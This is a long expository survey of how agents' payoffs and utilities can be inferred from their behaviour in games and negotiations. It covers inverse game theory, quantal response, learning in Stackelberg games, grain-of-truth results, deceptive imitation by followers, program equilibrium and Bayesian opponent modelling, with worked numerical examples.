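A modeller that only wants to predict behaviour does not have to choose among the possible payoffs. Waugh, Ziebart and Bagnell (2013), in *Computational Rationalization*, consider players such as drivers choosing routes on shared roads. The modeller knows the features of each outcome, such as travel time and distance, but not how much drivers care about each feature. It measures how far the drivers are from equilibrium by their *regret*, the most that any driver could gain on average by choosing differently. It then considers only predictions whose regret is no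 higher than that of the observed behaviour, whatever weights the drivers give to the features. Among these it picks the most random one, which minimises the worst-case prediction error. If the observed drivers were close to equilibrium under their true weights, the predicted behaviour is at least as close, although the modeller never learns the weights. This guarantee holds only if the modeller has listed the right features.

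### An offer that no amount of data can correct

In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a responder a share s of a pot worth 1. If the responder refuses, neither gets anything. In experiments, people often refuse low offers. *Weak identifiability and its consequences in strategic settings* (Clifton, 2021) considers two explanations. The responder may dislike unfair treatment, or may expect that a reputation for refusing low offers will bring better ones later.

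The responder treats offers below 0.4 as unfair. Accepting an unfair offer s is worth s − F, where F is the utility the responder loses by accepting it. Refusing is worth I, the future gain the responder expects from refusing. The responder therefore accepts an unfair offer when s is greater than F + I, and it accepts any offer of 0.4 or more.

Suppose the proposer has watched this responder refuse every offer below 0.2 and accept every offer above it. The proposer now knows that F + I = 0.2 and considers two models. In the fairness model, F = 0.15 and I = 0.05. In the reputation model, F = 0.05 and I = 0.15. Both models make the same prediction about every offer in the record, so Bayes' rule leaves their probabilities at their prior values.

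The proposer then plays the responder in a game that both know will not be repeated. A reputation no longer benefits the responder, so it accepts any offer above F. Let p be the probability that the proposer assigns to the reputation model.

| Offer | Proposer's payoff if the fairness model is true | Proposer's payoff if the reputation model is true | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Just above 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
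| Just above 0.05 | 0 (refused) | 0.95 | 0.95p |

The low offer looks better to the proposer when 0.95p exceeds 0.85, which means p is above about 0.895. In Clifton's example the fairness model is true. A proposer with p = 0.5 offers 0.15 and gets a deal, but one with p = 0.9 offers 0.05 and gets nothing. The second proposer gave up a certain 0.85 because it estimated that the low offer's expected payoff was 0.005 higher.

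Clifton chose the prior of 0.9 to produce this failure. If nine in ten such responders cared mainly about reputation, the low offer would be a sensible gamble. If they did not, more games of the same kind would not correct the proposer, but a different kind would quickly distinguish the two models. In a game that it knew to be the last, the responder would accept an offer of 0.10 under the reputation model and refuse it under the fairness model.

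Clifton argues that such ties between models are more common in strategic settings because there is more to model. The reputation explanation already includes the responder's beliefs about how future proposers will react to its refusals. With more than two agents, the modeller must also consider what each believes about the others. Agents may also hide their aims.

### What random play adds

If a hunter always chooses Stag, the modeller can infer only that Stag's expected payoff is at least as high as the alternative's, but if the hunter chooses Stag 78% of the time, the modeller can sometimes write an equation for the difference. In a *quantal response equilibrium*, each player is Boltzmann-rational given how the others actually play, including their mistakes. Machine-learning papers often call this *entropy-regularised* play because it results from adding a bonus for randomness to each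 player's payoff.

Freihaut and Ramponi work this out for the stag hunt with β = 0.5 for hunter 1 and β = 1 for hunter 2. In equilibrium, hunter 1 then chooses Stag 78.4% of the time and hunter 2 does so 89.4% of the time. Let G be what a hunter gains by choosing Stag instead of Hare when the other chooses Stag, and H what it gains by choosing Hare instead of Stag when the other chooses Hare. If the modeller knows both values of β and knows that the two hunters have the same payoffs, it can write

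0.5 × (0.894G − 0.106H) = log(0.784 / 0.216)

1 × (0.784G − 0.216H) = log(0.894 / 0.106)

The solution is G ≈ 3 and H ≈ 1, as in the true game. "Stag is always best" has G = 2 and H = −1, and "Clash over hare" has G = 0 and H = −9, so the modeller can now exclude both.

The example requires the hunters to have the same payoffs but different levels of noise. If both had the same β, they would choose Stag equally often and the second equation would repeat the first. If their payoffs differed, each hunter would add one equation but two unknowns.

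Freihaut and Ramponi also treat the noisy equilibrium as unique, which is correct for these values of β but not for all values. With β = 5 for both hunters, the same game has one equilibrium in which they nearly always choose Stag and another in which they choose Hare about 99% of the time. A modeller who had inferred the payoffs correctly would still not know which equilibrium to expect.

A negotiator who knew the exact values of G and H still could not tell from them whether hunter 1 would agree to move from joint hare hunting to joint stag hunting. Suppose hunter 1 gets an extra 5 whenever hunter 2 hunts hare, perhaps because hunter 2 shares its catch. Hunter 1's payoffs are then 3 when both choose Stag, 6 when both choose Hare, 5 when it alone chooses Stag and 0 when it alone chooses Hare. Its own choice does not affect the bonus, so it plays exactly as before. But the move to joint stag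 hunting now lowers its payoff by 3, whereas without the bonus it would raise it by 2.

*Inverse Game Theory for Stackelberg Games* (Wu, Fang and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for an agent that responds to another's move. Adding any amount that depends only on the other agent's action to the responding agent's payoffs leaves its responses unchanged. Its responses therefore show how it ranks its own options, but not how much it would give up to change what the other agent does.

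### Mistakes as measurements

Wu and colleagues study *Stackelberg games*, in which a leader commits to an action, or to a random mix of actions, and a follower observes the commitment and responds. The leader might be a shop setting a price, and the follower a customer. In their example, the leader knows its own payoffs but not the follower's. Each entry in the table gives the leader's payoff, then the follower's.

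| | Follower: Left | Follower: Right |
|---|---|---|
| Leader: Top | 100, 0.9 | 0.9, 1 |
| Leader: Bottom | −99, 0.9 | 1.1, 1 |

A perfectly rational follower always plays Right, so the leader should play Bottom for a payoff of 1.1. The leader will then never find out whether Left is worth 0.9 or 0 to the follower.

A Boltzmann-rational follower with β = 8 plays Left 31% of the time. The leader can infer from this frequency that Left is worth 0.1 less than Right to the follower, since log(0.31 / 0.69) / 8 = −0.1. The leader also learns that it should avoid Bottom, which loses 29.9 on average against this follower, while Top earns 31.6.

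The same calculation works in larger games. If the leader has m actions and can observe the follower's exact probabilities, Wu and colleagues prove that m observations are enough, one for each leader action, however many actions the follower has. These recover the follower's utility up to the additions described above. If the leader sees only one follower action at a time, the number of observations it needs grows roughly as

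m log(mn/δ) / (ρε²),

where n is the number of follower actions, δ is the acceptable chance of failure, ε is the tolerated error and ρ is the probability of the follower's rarest action. Earlier methods for perfectly rational followers can require a number that grows exponentially with the size of the game in the worst case.

Mistakes are most informative when the follower is neither too careful nor too careless. With β = 100, the follower in the table would play Left about once in 22,000 rounds, so the leader would need a very long record to estimate the difference. At the other extreme, a follower with β near zero chooses almost at random whatever its payoffs are.

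The method also requires a value for β, which Wu and colleagues treat as given. They cite estimates between 4 and 16 from experiments with people, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. If β were 4 in the example, playing Left 31% of the time would imply a difference of 0.2, twice as large as before. Wu and colleagues tested the method only on simulated games, in some cases with ten million follower responses.

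### Which assumptions make payoffs identifiable

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, so a single table of payoffs describes both players. If each player has ten actions, the table has 100 entries, but the players' action frequencies supply only 18 independent numbers, nine from each player. To infer the payoffs, the modeller has to add assumptions about how they are related.

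*Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games* (Liao, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) assumes that each payoff is a weighted sum of d known features. It proves that the weights can be identified from quantal response behaviour with a known β if and only if d of the resulting equations are linearly independent. In the ten-action game, this allows at most 18 features. If the condition fails, the method returns the whole set of weights that fit.

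Liao and colleagues' method is quick because it estimates the players' action frequencies and puts these straight into the equations, without solving the game. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (2026) describes inverse learning from quantal response equilibria as generally intractable, because computing such an equilibrium is as hard as computing a Nash equilibrium. That is a serious obstacle for methods that have to solve the game again for every candidate set of payoffs.

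*Blind Inverse Game Theory* (Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed, 2025) drops the assumption that the modeller knows β. As in the single-agent case, behaviour alone then leaves the scale of the payoffs open. The paper fixes the scale by requiring the squares of the weights to sum to 1. The weights and β are then both identifiable if the rank condition holds and the players do not choose uniformly at random.

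In simulations with ten actions per player, five features and 10,000 observations, Virk and colleagues' method missed the true weights by 0.12 on average. The standard method missed by 0.14 when it used the true noise level (1/β), by 0.50 when it assumed half the true level and by 1.04 when it assumed double. The last two errors are almost entirely due to scale, because halving or doubling a weight vector of size 1 produces an error of 0.5 or 1. The relative weights were about right in every case. The new method assumes the overall size of the weights, so it cannot infer how high the stakes are. Virk and colleagues show that if the assumed size is wrong, the estimated noise level is wrong in the same proportion and the relative weights remain accurate.

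These results have limited use in negotiation, because players in a zero-sum game have nothing to negotiate about. Freihaut and Ramponi show an even narrower result, that payoffs in a zero-sum game are identifiable up to a constant if each payoff is the sum of one term for each player's action. But in a one-round game of this kind, each player's best action doesn't depend on what the other does, so the assumption removes the interaction that made the problem hard.

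*Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems* (Villin and Dimitrakakis, 2025) models agents whose interests can overlap. Each agent cares about its own reward plus λ times the average reward of the others in its group. A selfish agent has λ = 0, a helpful one has a positive λ and a spiteful one has a negative λ. A cook who leaves the stove free for a colleague may be helpful or may prefer chopping vegetables. A modeller who sees the cook work with several colleagues can tell the difference, because a helpful cook adapts to what each colleague wants.

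Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that a modeller who observes every agent in two groups that are different enough can identify each λ exactly and each agent's own rewards up to a constant. They assume that the agents know each other's rewards and that each agent is equally altruistic towards all the others. In random three-player games, their best method had an altruism error of 0.35 with data from one group and 0.02 with the same amount of data spread over four groups, on a scale where random guessing scores 1. A second method, which assumed quantal response, depended much less on having several groups, with errors of 0.06 for one group and 0.04 for four.

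They also tested the inferred rewards in a simulated kitchen where all the observed cooks were slightly spiteful. They used the rewards to build artificial cooks with any chosen level of altruism. Rewards inferred from several groups produced partners that were as helpful as intended. When an existing method inferred the rewards from one group, raising the altruism level did not help the human-like partner and sometimes left it worse off.

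### Rare actions and the amount of data

A modeller who cannot justify such assumptions can estimate the whole set of payoffs that fit the observed behaviour. In *Optimal Rates for Feasible Payoff Set Estimation in Games*, Barbara, Poiani and colleagues (2026) find that no finite number of observations is always enough to do this for exact Nash equilibria.

If a modeller assumes that players are in an exact equilibrium, rare actions can greatly affect the inferred payoffs. Suppose player 2 always does the same thing and player 1 chooses between Left and Right. If player 1 always plays Right, the modeller can conclude that Right is at least as good as Left. But if player 1 plays Left even once in a million rounds, the two must be equally good, since a perfectly rational player would never choose a worse action. The set of possible payoffs shrinks abruptly, yet a record of a thousand rounds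 would almost certainly look the same in both cases.

The same evidence can imply very different payoffs under quantal response and exact equilibrium. If a player chooses Left once in a thousand rounds, a modeller who assumes quantal response with β = 8 infers that Left is worse by log(999) / 8 = 0.86, on a scale where utilities run from 0 to 1. A modeller who assumes exact equilibrium infers a difference of zero. Neither can tell from the frequencies alone which assumption is right.

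Barbara and colleagues make the problem solvable in two ways. One is to assume that players choose every action they use at all with at least some minimum probability. The modeller then needs enough observations to see all of these actions, plus a number that grows as 1/ε², where ε is the tolerated error in the payoffs. The other is to assume only that each player is within α of its best possible payoff. The number then grows as

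(n + log(1/δ)) / (ε²α),

where n is the number of actions per player and δ is again the chance of failure. Making α ten times smaller therefore requires ten times as much data, so the closer the modeller assumes the players are to perfect rationality, the more it has to observe.

A simple method achieves these rates when ε is small. It lists all the payoffs for which the observed frequencies would be an exact or approximate equilibrium. Barbara and colleagues prove that no method can do substantially better in the worst case. More data make the estimate of this set more accurate but don't shrink the set itself, because the same behavior is consistent with all the payoffs in it.

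Real observations may not fit any single equilibrium. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (Feik, Pinson and Paccagnan, 2026) estimates the payoffs that minimise the total amount players could have gained by changing their own actions. In simulated competition between firms that choose how much to produce, the method stayed accurate with noisy and inconsistent data, while an established approach gave degenerate estimates.

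### Learning only what the decision needs

A modeller with a decision to make may not need the true payoffs or the full set of possible ones. Suppose rangers can patrol the north or the south of a park, and poachers with β = 1 choose where to hunt. The rangers have always patrolled the north, and the poachers go south 73% of the time, so the south is worth 1 more to them. They may value both areas equally, with a patrol making an area worth 1 less to them. Or the south may have more animals and the patrol may not bother them.

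The best plan for rangers who want to be where the poachers are depends on whether the poachers avoid patrols or ignore them. Poachers who avoid patrols will move north as soon as the rangers move south, so the best plan is to split the patrols evenly, which meets the poachers 50% of the time. If the poachers ignore patrols, the best plan is to patrol the south every time, which meets them 73% of the time. Always patrolling the south would meet poachers who avoid patrols only 27% of the time. A few weeks of southern patrols would help the rangers choose between the plans in a way that more years of northern patrols would not.

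Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi (2026) prove in *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* that, in some games, no method that observes responses to a single fixed leader policy, whichever policy that is, can guarantee a loss below a certain amount with a probability of more than one half, even with unlimited data. Loss is how much worse the leader does than if it had known the follower's true rewards.

Their alternative is for the leader to experiment. After each response, the leader re-estimates the follower's rewards, then chooses the policy whose response should most reduce its remaining uncertainty. After K responses, the guaranteed limit on the loss is proportional to 1/√K, so four times as many responses halve it. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate by more than logarithmic factors. In a simulation of anti-poaching patrols, the method roughly matched or beat all the alternatives,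 including some that could observe the equilibrium itself.

The guarantee requires the leader to know β and the features the follower's rewards depend on. It also requires a preliminary round of experiments whose length grows exponentially with β and with the size of the rewards, although Bergerault and colleagues note that the method can run with a shorter round in practice.

An outside observer can experiment by changing the payoffs. In *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (2025), an observer pays the players according to what they do and sends them signals. The players only need to learn well enough that, over time, they do about as well as if they had always taken the single action that turned out best. They need not be in equilibrium. Suppose a hunter in the true stag hunt faces a partner who always chooses Hare, and the observer pays the hunter for choosing Stag. The hunter will switch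 to Stag once the payment exceeds 1, and the observer learns that H = 1. This works if the hunter simply learns which action gives it the highest payoff, but a hunter that knows the observer is testing how much payment it needs has a reason to hold out for more.

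## Theory: counterparts that learn, conceal their aims or disclose them

In most of the results so far, the counterpart followed a fixed policy while the modeller learned about it. A counterpart that is also learning will change its behaviour as its model of the modeller improves. If it realises that the modeller is studying it, it may also behave misleadingly.

### When two learners come to predict each other

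Suppose two players repeat the same game indefinitely, each seeing the other's actions but knowing only its own payoffs. Each starts with a prior over the other's possible policies, updates it by Bayes' rule after every round, and chooses the policy with the highest expected discounted payoff. Kalai and Lehrer (1993) proved in *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* that if neither player's prior rules out what the other actually does, both eventually predict the course of play accurately. From then on, their play approximates some Nash equilibrium of the repeated game.

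The simplest way to meet this condition is for each prior to contain a *grain of truth*, meaning that it gives the counterpart's actual policy a positive probability, however small. Suppose the actual policy is deterministic and a modeller gives it a probability of 1 in 1,000. The probability the modeller assigns to the whole record of play then never falls below 1 in 1,000, because the actual policy alone contributes that much. This probability more than halves each time the counterpart does something the modeller considered less likely than not, so that can happen at most nine times, however long the game lasts.

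*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the prisoner's dilemma. In a typical version, each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and the other player 0. Each player believes the other will cooperate until some round chosen in advance, which may never come, or until it sees a defection, and will then defect forever. The best reply to this belief is a policy of the same kind, which cooperates until the other seems likely enough to defect soon and then defects first. Each player therefore does something the other thought possible, and they end up either cooperating forever or defecting forever.

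If they end up defecting, each predicts the other's actions perfectly but never learns how long the other would have gone on cooperating.

Kalai and Lehrer's condition is sufficient for convergence but not necessary. Sandroni (2000), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Convergence to Nash Equilibrium*, gave the first conditions that are both. Finding priors that meet any such condition is the harder problem. Suppose the players in the example also consider tit-for-tat, which cooperates first and then copies the other's last action. Leike and colleagues note that the best reply is then no longer on the list. For instance, a player may do better by defecting once and then cooperating again to see whether the other forgives, but no policy on the list does that. Adding this new policy can create further best replies that are not on the list.

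### Why good prediction and optimal play can conflict

The problem is worst in games where a player can exploit an opponent's predictability. In matching pennies, players A and B each show Heads or Tails. A wins a dollar from B if the coins match and loses a dollar to B if they differ. In the only equilibrium, both choose at random with equal probabilities.

John Nachbar argued in 1997 that a grain of truth is hard to obtain in such games. *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001), by Foster and Young, illustrates his point with players who care only about the current round and who each believe that the other shows Heads with a fixed but unknown probability. Suppose they initially treat all such probabilities as equally likely, and that after ten rounds A has shown Heads six times and B seven times. A now expects Heads from B with probability 8/12, so A shows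 Heads for certain. B expects Heads from A with probability 7/12, so B shows Tails for certain. Neither randomises as the other expected, so optimal play has taken both players outside the set of policies they thought possible.

Nachbar proved a general version. As Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) summarise it in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, no set of policies for a game like matching pennies can have all of these properties:

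- each player learns to predict any policy in the set;
- the set stays the same under simple changes to its policies, such as swapping Heads and Tails;
- for every random policy, the set contains a deterministic one that only takes actions to which the random policy gives more than some minimum probability;
- each player always has a nearly optimal reply in the set.

The conflict is easiest to see if A's best policy is deterministic. The set then also contains a policy for B that predicts A's next move and beats it. A loses every round against this policy, but would be winning if it had learned to predict B's moves. The third property prevents A from avoiding these losses by randomising.

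Foster and Young's theorem assumes that the players don't know each other's payoffs, but it assumes nothing about their priors or how they learn from what they observe. In their example, players A and B each show Heads or Tails, and the loser buys the winner a snack. If both show Heads, B buys A an ice cream, and if both show Tails, a milk shake. If A shows Heads and B shows Tails, A buys B a coke, and if A shows Tails and B shows Heads, a bag of chips. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

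Suppose again that the players care only about the current round. If B is certain to show Heads and A predicts this, A will show Heads too. But then B, if it predicts well, will show Tails instead. The two therefore cannot both predict accurately while both choose with certainty, and at least one of them must be randomising. A perfectly rational player randomises only if its two actions are worth exactly the same to it. If B expects Heads from A with probability 0.127, this means that

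0.127 × u(buy ice cream) + 0.873 × u(eat chips) = 0.127 × u(drink coke) + 0.873 × u(buy milk shake),

where u is B's utility. The left side is the value of Heads to B and the right side the value of Tails. Ten rounds have 4¹⁰ possible histories, about a million, so any learning rule can produce at most about a million different predictions at this point. B's utilities, however, could be any real numbers within some range. The probability that they satisfy one of these equations exactly is zero. The same holds in every later round, so in each round someone is predicting badly.

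Patient players are harder to analyse because they might follow complicated patterns without randomising, and their opponents might be able to predict these patterns for a while. Foster and Young therefore consider a long stretch in which both players predict well. Since the game is almost zero-sum and either player can get about zero by tossing a coin, neither can expect to gain much over the stretch. Both must therefore randomise throughout it, because if one player's next move were nearly certain, the other could exploit it and easily win. A player who randomises in every round must be indifferent between showing Heads throughout the stretch and showing Tails throughout. If the stretch is long enough, raising the player's payoffs from Heads while holding the others fixed makes Heads steadily more attractive, so at most one value makes the two plans equally good. A random draw from a continuous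 range has zero probability of hitting that value.

The published conclusion is that, a positive fraction of the time, some player's predicted probability differs substantially from the true one. The main theorem covers two-player games that are close to zero-sum and in which both players randomize over all their actions in every equilibrium. It doesn't cover the stag hunt, where two hunters can settle on Stag and predict each other perfectly. A corollary shows that prediction fails with positive probability in any finite game if normally distributed errors disturb the payoffs, but this probability may be very small.

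The argument relies heavily on exact rationality. A Boltzmann-rational player randomises whether or not it is indifferent, so the last step fails for noisy players. The theorem also concerns the players' predictions of each other, not an outside observer's predictions of them. If both players in matching pennies best-respond to the other's past frequencies, their long-run frequencies approach the equilibrium. An outside observer could learn these frequencies while the players kept mispredicting each other.

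### Agents that contain their own best replies

Leike and colleagues answered the impossibility results by constructing a large class of policies that has a grain of truth. It contains every policy a computer program can follow, as well as the best replies to beliefs about the class itself.

If two programs each predict the other by running a copy of it, neither ever finishes. To avoid this circularity, Leike and colleagues give the programs access to a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that answers questions of the form "Is this program's probability of outputting 1 greater than p?", even about programs that use the oracle themselves. Suppose a program queries the oracle about whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. Any definite answer would be wrong, but the oracle may answer at random when the probability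 is exactly p. If it answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly ½, so the random answer is allowed.

Random answers also explain how the construction avoids the earlier results. The class contains random policies that no deterministic policy in it can imitate, so it lacks the third property on Nachbar's list. Foster and Young's argument does not apply here because the payoffs must be computable, which rules out arbitrary real numbers. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle can influence the players' beliefs enough to make Heads and Tails worth exactly the same.

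Wyeth and colleagues say that the 2016 paper did not fully prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, and they supply one. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over the class converge to approximate equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care little about the future end up choosing heads or tails at random with roughly equal probability.

If the players do not know the game, a grain of truth is not enough. Leike and colleagues describe two players who do not know that they are playing matching pennies. One repeats Heads, Heads, Tails, while the other always shows Heads. Both could do better, but each is nearly certain that departing from its routine would end all future reward, so neither tries. Leike and colleagues avoid this problem by using *Thompson sampling*. The agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its current probabilities, acts for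 a while as if it were true, and then picks again. This makes the agent explore enough that its probability of playing an almost optimal reply approaches 1 over time.

These results concern what is possible in principle. A program can approximate the oracle ever more closely but cannot compute how close its approximation is. All the players must also use the same oracle, which fixes one consistent set of mutual beliefs for all of them. Agents built by different designers may have no such common starting point.

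### Reasoning well from different priors

In the *prior selection problem*, two agents that each reason correctly can still fail to cooperate because they start from different priors about each other. Suppose a supplier tells a buyer that it has irrevocably bound itself to stop deliveries unless the buyer pays $4 more. If deliveries stop, both lose $10. Some suppliers can bind themselves this way and others are bluffing, but both make the same statement. The buyer should pay if the probability that the supplier is bound is above 0.4, since refusing then costs more than $4 on average.

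The supplier can bind itself and assumes the buyer puts this probability at 0.6. It expects the buyer to pay, so it makes the commitment. But the buyer puts the probability at 0.3, expects refusing to cost $3, and refuses. Deliveries stop and both lose $10. If both had used 0.6 and known it, the buyer would have paid. If both had used 0.3, the supplier would not have made the commitment.

Game theorists usually avoid the problem by assuming that the players have a common prior. Separately designed agents have no obvious reason to share one, and they may not have time to learn. An agent whose prior contains a grain of truth is guaranteed to predict accurately eventually, but here the loss comes in the first round. More data may not help if the competing explanations predict the same behavior, as with the responder who refused low offers.

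The agents' designers could agree in advance on a method for turning shared data into probabilities. Averaging the probabilities that the agents report would work less well, because the buyer has a reason to understate how seriously it takes the threat.

### Acting like someone else

In game theory, an agent's *types* are the possible versions of it that differ in private information, such as costs. Types are *pooling* when they act alike. If every type is equally likely to take an action, a modeller who sees that action learns nothing about which type it faces. The bluffing supplier and the bound one pool when they issue the same threat.

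An agent can also pool with another type to mislead the modeller. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (2019), by Gan and colleagues, studies a leader who learns a follower's payoffs from its responses and then commits to the strategy that seems best. The follower may respond throughout as if it had another type's payoffs.

Suppose a buyer values each delivery at $120 and can offer $105 or $115. The lowest price the supplier will accept is either $100 or $110, and if the supplier refuses, neither side gains anything. The table shows what each side gains if the supplier accepts.

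| Offer | Buyer | Supplier with a floor of $100 | Supplier with a floor of $110 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $105 | 15 | 5 | −5 |
| $115 | 5 | 15 | 5 |

The buyer makes some test offers to find out which supplier it faces. An honest supplier with a floor of $100 accepts $105, and the buyer then offers $105 on every later contract. If the supplier instead refuses $105 and accepts only $115, the buyer can't tell it from a supplier with a floor of $110 and offers $115 from then on. The supplier loses $5 on each test offer it refuses and gains $10 on each later contract, so the deception pays if there is more than one later contract for every two test offers at $105.

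More test offers would only make the buyer more confident in the wrong floor. The methods for inferring a follower's payoffs from its responses would likewise recover the payoffs it is imitating. A round that both sides know is the last would reveal more, as in the ultimatum game. The buyer can also limit its losses by accounting for possible deception when it decides in advance how to treat each apparent type.

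### Learning to cooperate when utilities are private

A counterpart may be willing to reveal its aims to a modeller that wants to help it, but only through conventions that the modeller doesn't know. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2025), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate in Populations of Socially Rational Agents*, study a newcomer that joins an established population, such as an AI system that assists surgeons. When an experienced surgeon works with an inexperienced one, each receives a payoff of 7 if both are cautious. If the experienced surgeon works fast, the experienced surgeon gets at most 5 and the inexperienced one at most 4. The newcomer has records of past pairs, including their types, but doesn't know its new partner's type.

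Loftin and colleagues assume that the members of a population are *consistent* and *compatible*. Members are consistent if, against any partner, each does nearly as well as it would have done with the best single action in hindsight. They are compatible if any two of them do about as well as in some equilibrium where no other equilibrium is better for one player without being worse for the other. An agent joining the population tries to minimise how far its partner's payoff falls below the partner's lowest payoff in any such equilibrium.

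Neither assumption is enough alone. Consistent partners may never reveal what they want. In one of the paper's examples, the partner's payoff depends only on which of two actions the newcomer takes, so the partner has no reason to prefer any action of its own. The newcomer therefore cannot learn the partner's type from its behaviour, however many records it has, and can only guess.

Compatible partners might open with a secret handshake, a sequence of actions that calls for a particular reply. If the other player gets the reply wrong, they might punish that player for the rest of the game. With ten actions and a six-step handshake, there can be 59,049 openings, and each extra step multiplies that number by nine. A newcomer has to have seen most of them to be reasonably safe. Even a population with both properties can use such a code, so a newcomer without any records can't be sure of cooperating.

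With both properties and enough records, however, the newcomer needs to imitate a member of the population only for the first m rounds. It can then commit to a fixed random mix of actions, without estimating the partner's utility function. To choose the mix, it picks one of the partner's past actions at random, with probability equal to how often the partner used it. It then copies the frequencies of its own actions in the rounds when the partner took that action. If the partner kept repeating that action, it would get the average payoff it had in those rounds. Averaged over the possible picks, this equals the partner's average payoff in the first m rounds, which was good because the population is compatible. A consistent partner will do about that well or better.

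Loftin and colleagues prove that the partner's expected shortfall per round, on a scale where payoffs run from 0 to 1, is at most

N^(2(m+1)) × m × log(K) / K

plus small terms for how far the population is from perfectly consistent and compatible. Here N is the number of actions and K is the number of recorded games. The formula still grows exponentially, but with the length of the imitation phase and not the whole game. With three actions and four rounds of imitation, bringing this term down to 0.1 takes about 41 million records. Five rounds take over 500 million, and imitating a full game of 20 rounds would take about 10²⁴.

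No hospital has 41 million records of suitable operations, so the guarantee is useful only if members reach a good outcome within very few rounds, or if further assumptions about their behaviour reduce the number of cases to learn. The guarantee also covers only the partner's payoff, so it offers no assurance to a negotiator with its own interests.

### Reading each other's programs

Agents that are programs could avoid some of these problems by showing each other their code. Moshe Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) analyses games in which each player submits a program that can read the other's text before acting. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a player could submit a program that cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both submit it, both get 2. If one player switched to any other program, the opponent's program would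 defect and the player who switched would get at most 1, so the pair is an equilibrium. Without access to each other's code, both would defect.

This program is brittle because an extra space in the other program's text makes it defect. A program that simulates the other, or proves something about what it will do, can tolerate such differences.

A program's text determines its whole policy, so a modeller that can analyse the text can find out which proposals the program will accept without inferring its goals. The goals may remain hidden, since many reward functions fit the same policy. Reading the program may also fail to reveal facts about the world that only its owner knows, such as what the goods cost.

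### Proving a private fact

In *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (2023), DiGiovanni and Clifton let agents disclose such facts conditionally, depending on what the other agent has committed to do. Suppose the buyer, who still values the goods at $120, makes one final offer, and the supplier accepts any offer that covers its floor. The floor is $100 with probability 0.6 and $110 with probability 0.4. Offering $110 earns the buyer a certain $10, while offering $100 earns $20 with probability 0.6, or $12 on average. The buyer therefore offers $100, and a profitable deal is lost 40% of the time.

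A supplier with a floor of $110 could prove it, perhaps with invoices, but the buyer would then offer exactly $110 and the supplier would gain nothing. The supplier does better to disclose only if the buyer's program commits to paying $115 to any supplier that proves the higher floor. With this commitment, the buyer now earns $5 from suppliers with the higher floor and still earns $20 from the others, because it can infer that any supplier that doesn't disclose has a floor of $100. Its average profit rises from $12 to $14, and every profitable deal goes through. DiGiovanni and Clifton prove that, under certain conditions, this kind of conditional disclosure can make fully efficient outcomes possible despite private information.

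The supplier needs to check the buyer's commitment, and the buyer needs to check the supplier's proof. If the buyer paid $115 to anyone who claimed a floor of $110 without proof, both types of supplier would make the claim and the buyer would earn only $5. The buyer does better to ignore such claims and go back to earning $12 on average, but then honest suppliers with the higher floor get no deal. Some facts are also harder to prove than others. Invoices can show what the goods cost, but not that no other customer is waiting.

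An unverified statement can still help when the speaker would not want the listener to believe it if it were false. In Freihaut and Ramponi's version of the stag hunt, both hunters get nothing if they choose differently. A hunter who plans to hunt hare therefore has no reason to announce that it will hunt stag, so the other hunter can believe an announcement of stag. By contrast, the supplier who claims a floor of $110 would like the buyer to believe it whether or not it is true.

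## Building prior knowledge into models of utility and acceptability

Some of the theoretical methods need millions of observations, far more than a negotiation provides. Hindriks and Tykhonov, in *Opponent Modelling in Automated Multi-Issue Negotiation Using Bayesian Learning*, put the typical number of moves before an agreement at about 5 to 30, and each bid carries little information. As Baarslag and colleagues note, programs can exchange thousands of bids in less than a minute, but people may exchange as few as ten.

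A modeller can learn from a few bids only if it rules out most possible utility functions before the first bid arrives. A buyer's agent might know from the seller's role that sellers prefer high prices, and from the structure of the domain that price and delivery date matter separately. It might also know a norm of the trade, such as how much suppliers usually add to their lowest acceptable price, or have records of how earlier suppliers behaved.

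### From bids to a utility function

Hindriks and Tykhonov's method, published in 2008, estimates how a counterpart values contracts with several issues, such as price, delivery date and quantity. It assumes that utility is *additive*, meaning that each issue contributes separately:

u(b) = w₁e₁(x₁) + w₂e₂(x₂) + … + wₙeₙ(xₙ)

Here xᵢ is what bid b proposes on issue i, eᵢ scores that proposal between 0 and 1, and wᵢ is the weight of the issue. The weights sum to 1.

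An additive utility function cannot represent interactions between issues, such as when a customer wants a left shoe only if the right one comes with it. For such cases, Baarslag and colleagues describe a method by Robu and colleagues that links items in a graph if customers value them more, or less, together than apart. The method takes the graph's initial structure from a database of anonymous past negotiations, because a single negotiation would be too short to reveal it.

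Hindriks and Tykhonov do not try to learn exact weights. They consider every possible ranking of the issues and turn each ranking into weights with the formula

wᵢ = 2rᵢ / (n(n + 1)),

where rᵢ is n for the most important issue and 1 for the least important. Two issues get weights of 2/3 and 1/3, and four issues get 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A counterpart with true weights of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 fits none of these rankings well. But a ranking is often enough to find a good trade, because the modeller needs only one issue that matters more to itself and another that matters more to the counterpart.

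Each score eᵢ has one of three shapes. A downhill score falls steadily as the value rises, as a buyer's score for price does. An uphill score rises steadily, as a seller's does. A triangular score rises to a peak and then falls, which suits an issue such as quantity. If the modeller knows the counterpart's role, it can give some shapes a higher prior than others. Otherwise it starts with equal probabilities. It later averages over the shapes that remain plausible, so a mixture of simple shapes can approximate a more complicated one.

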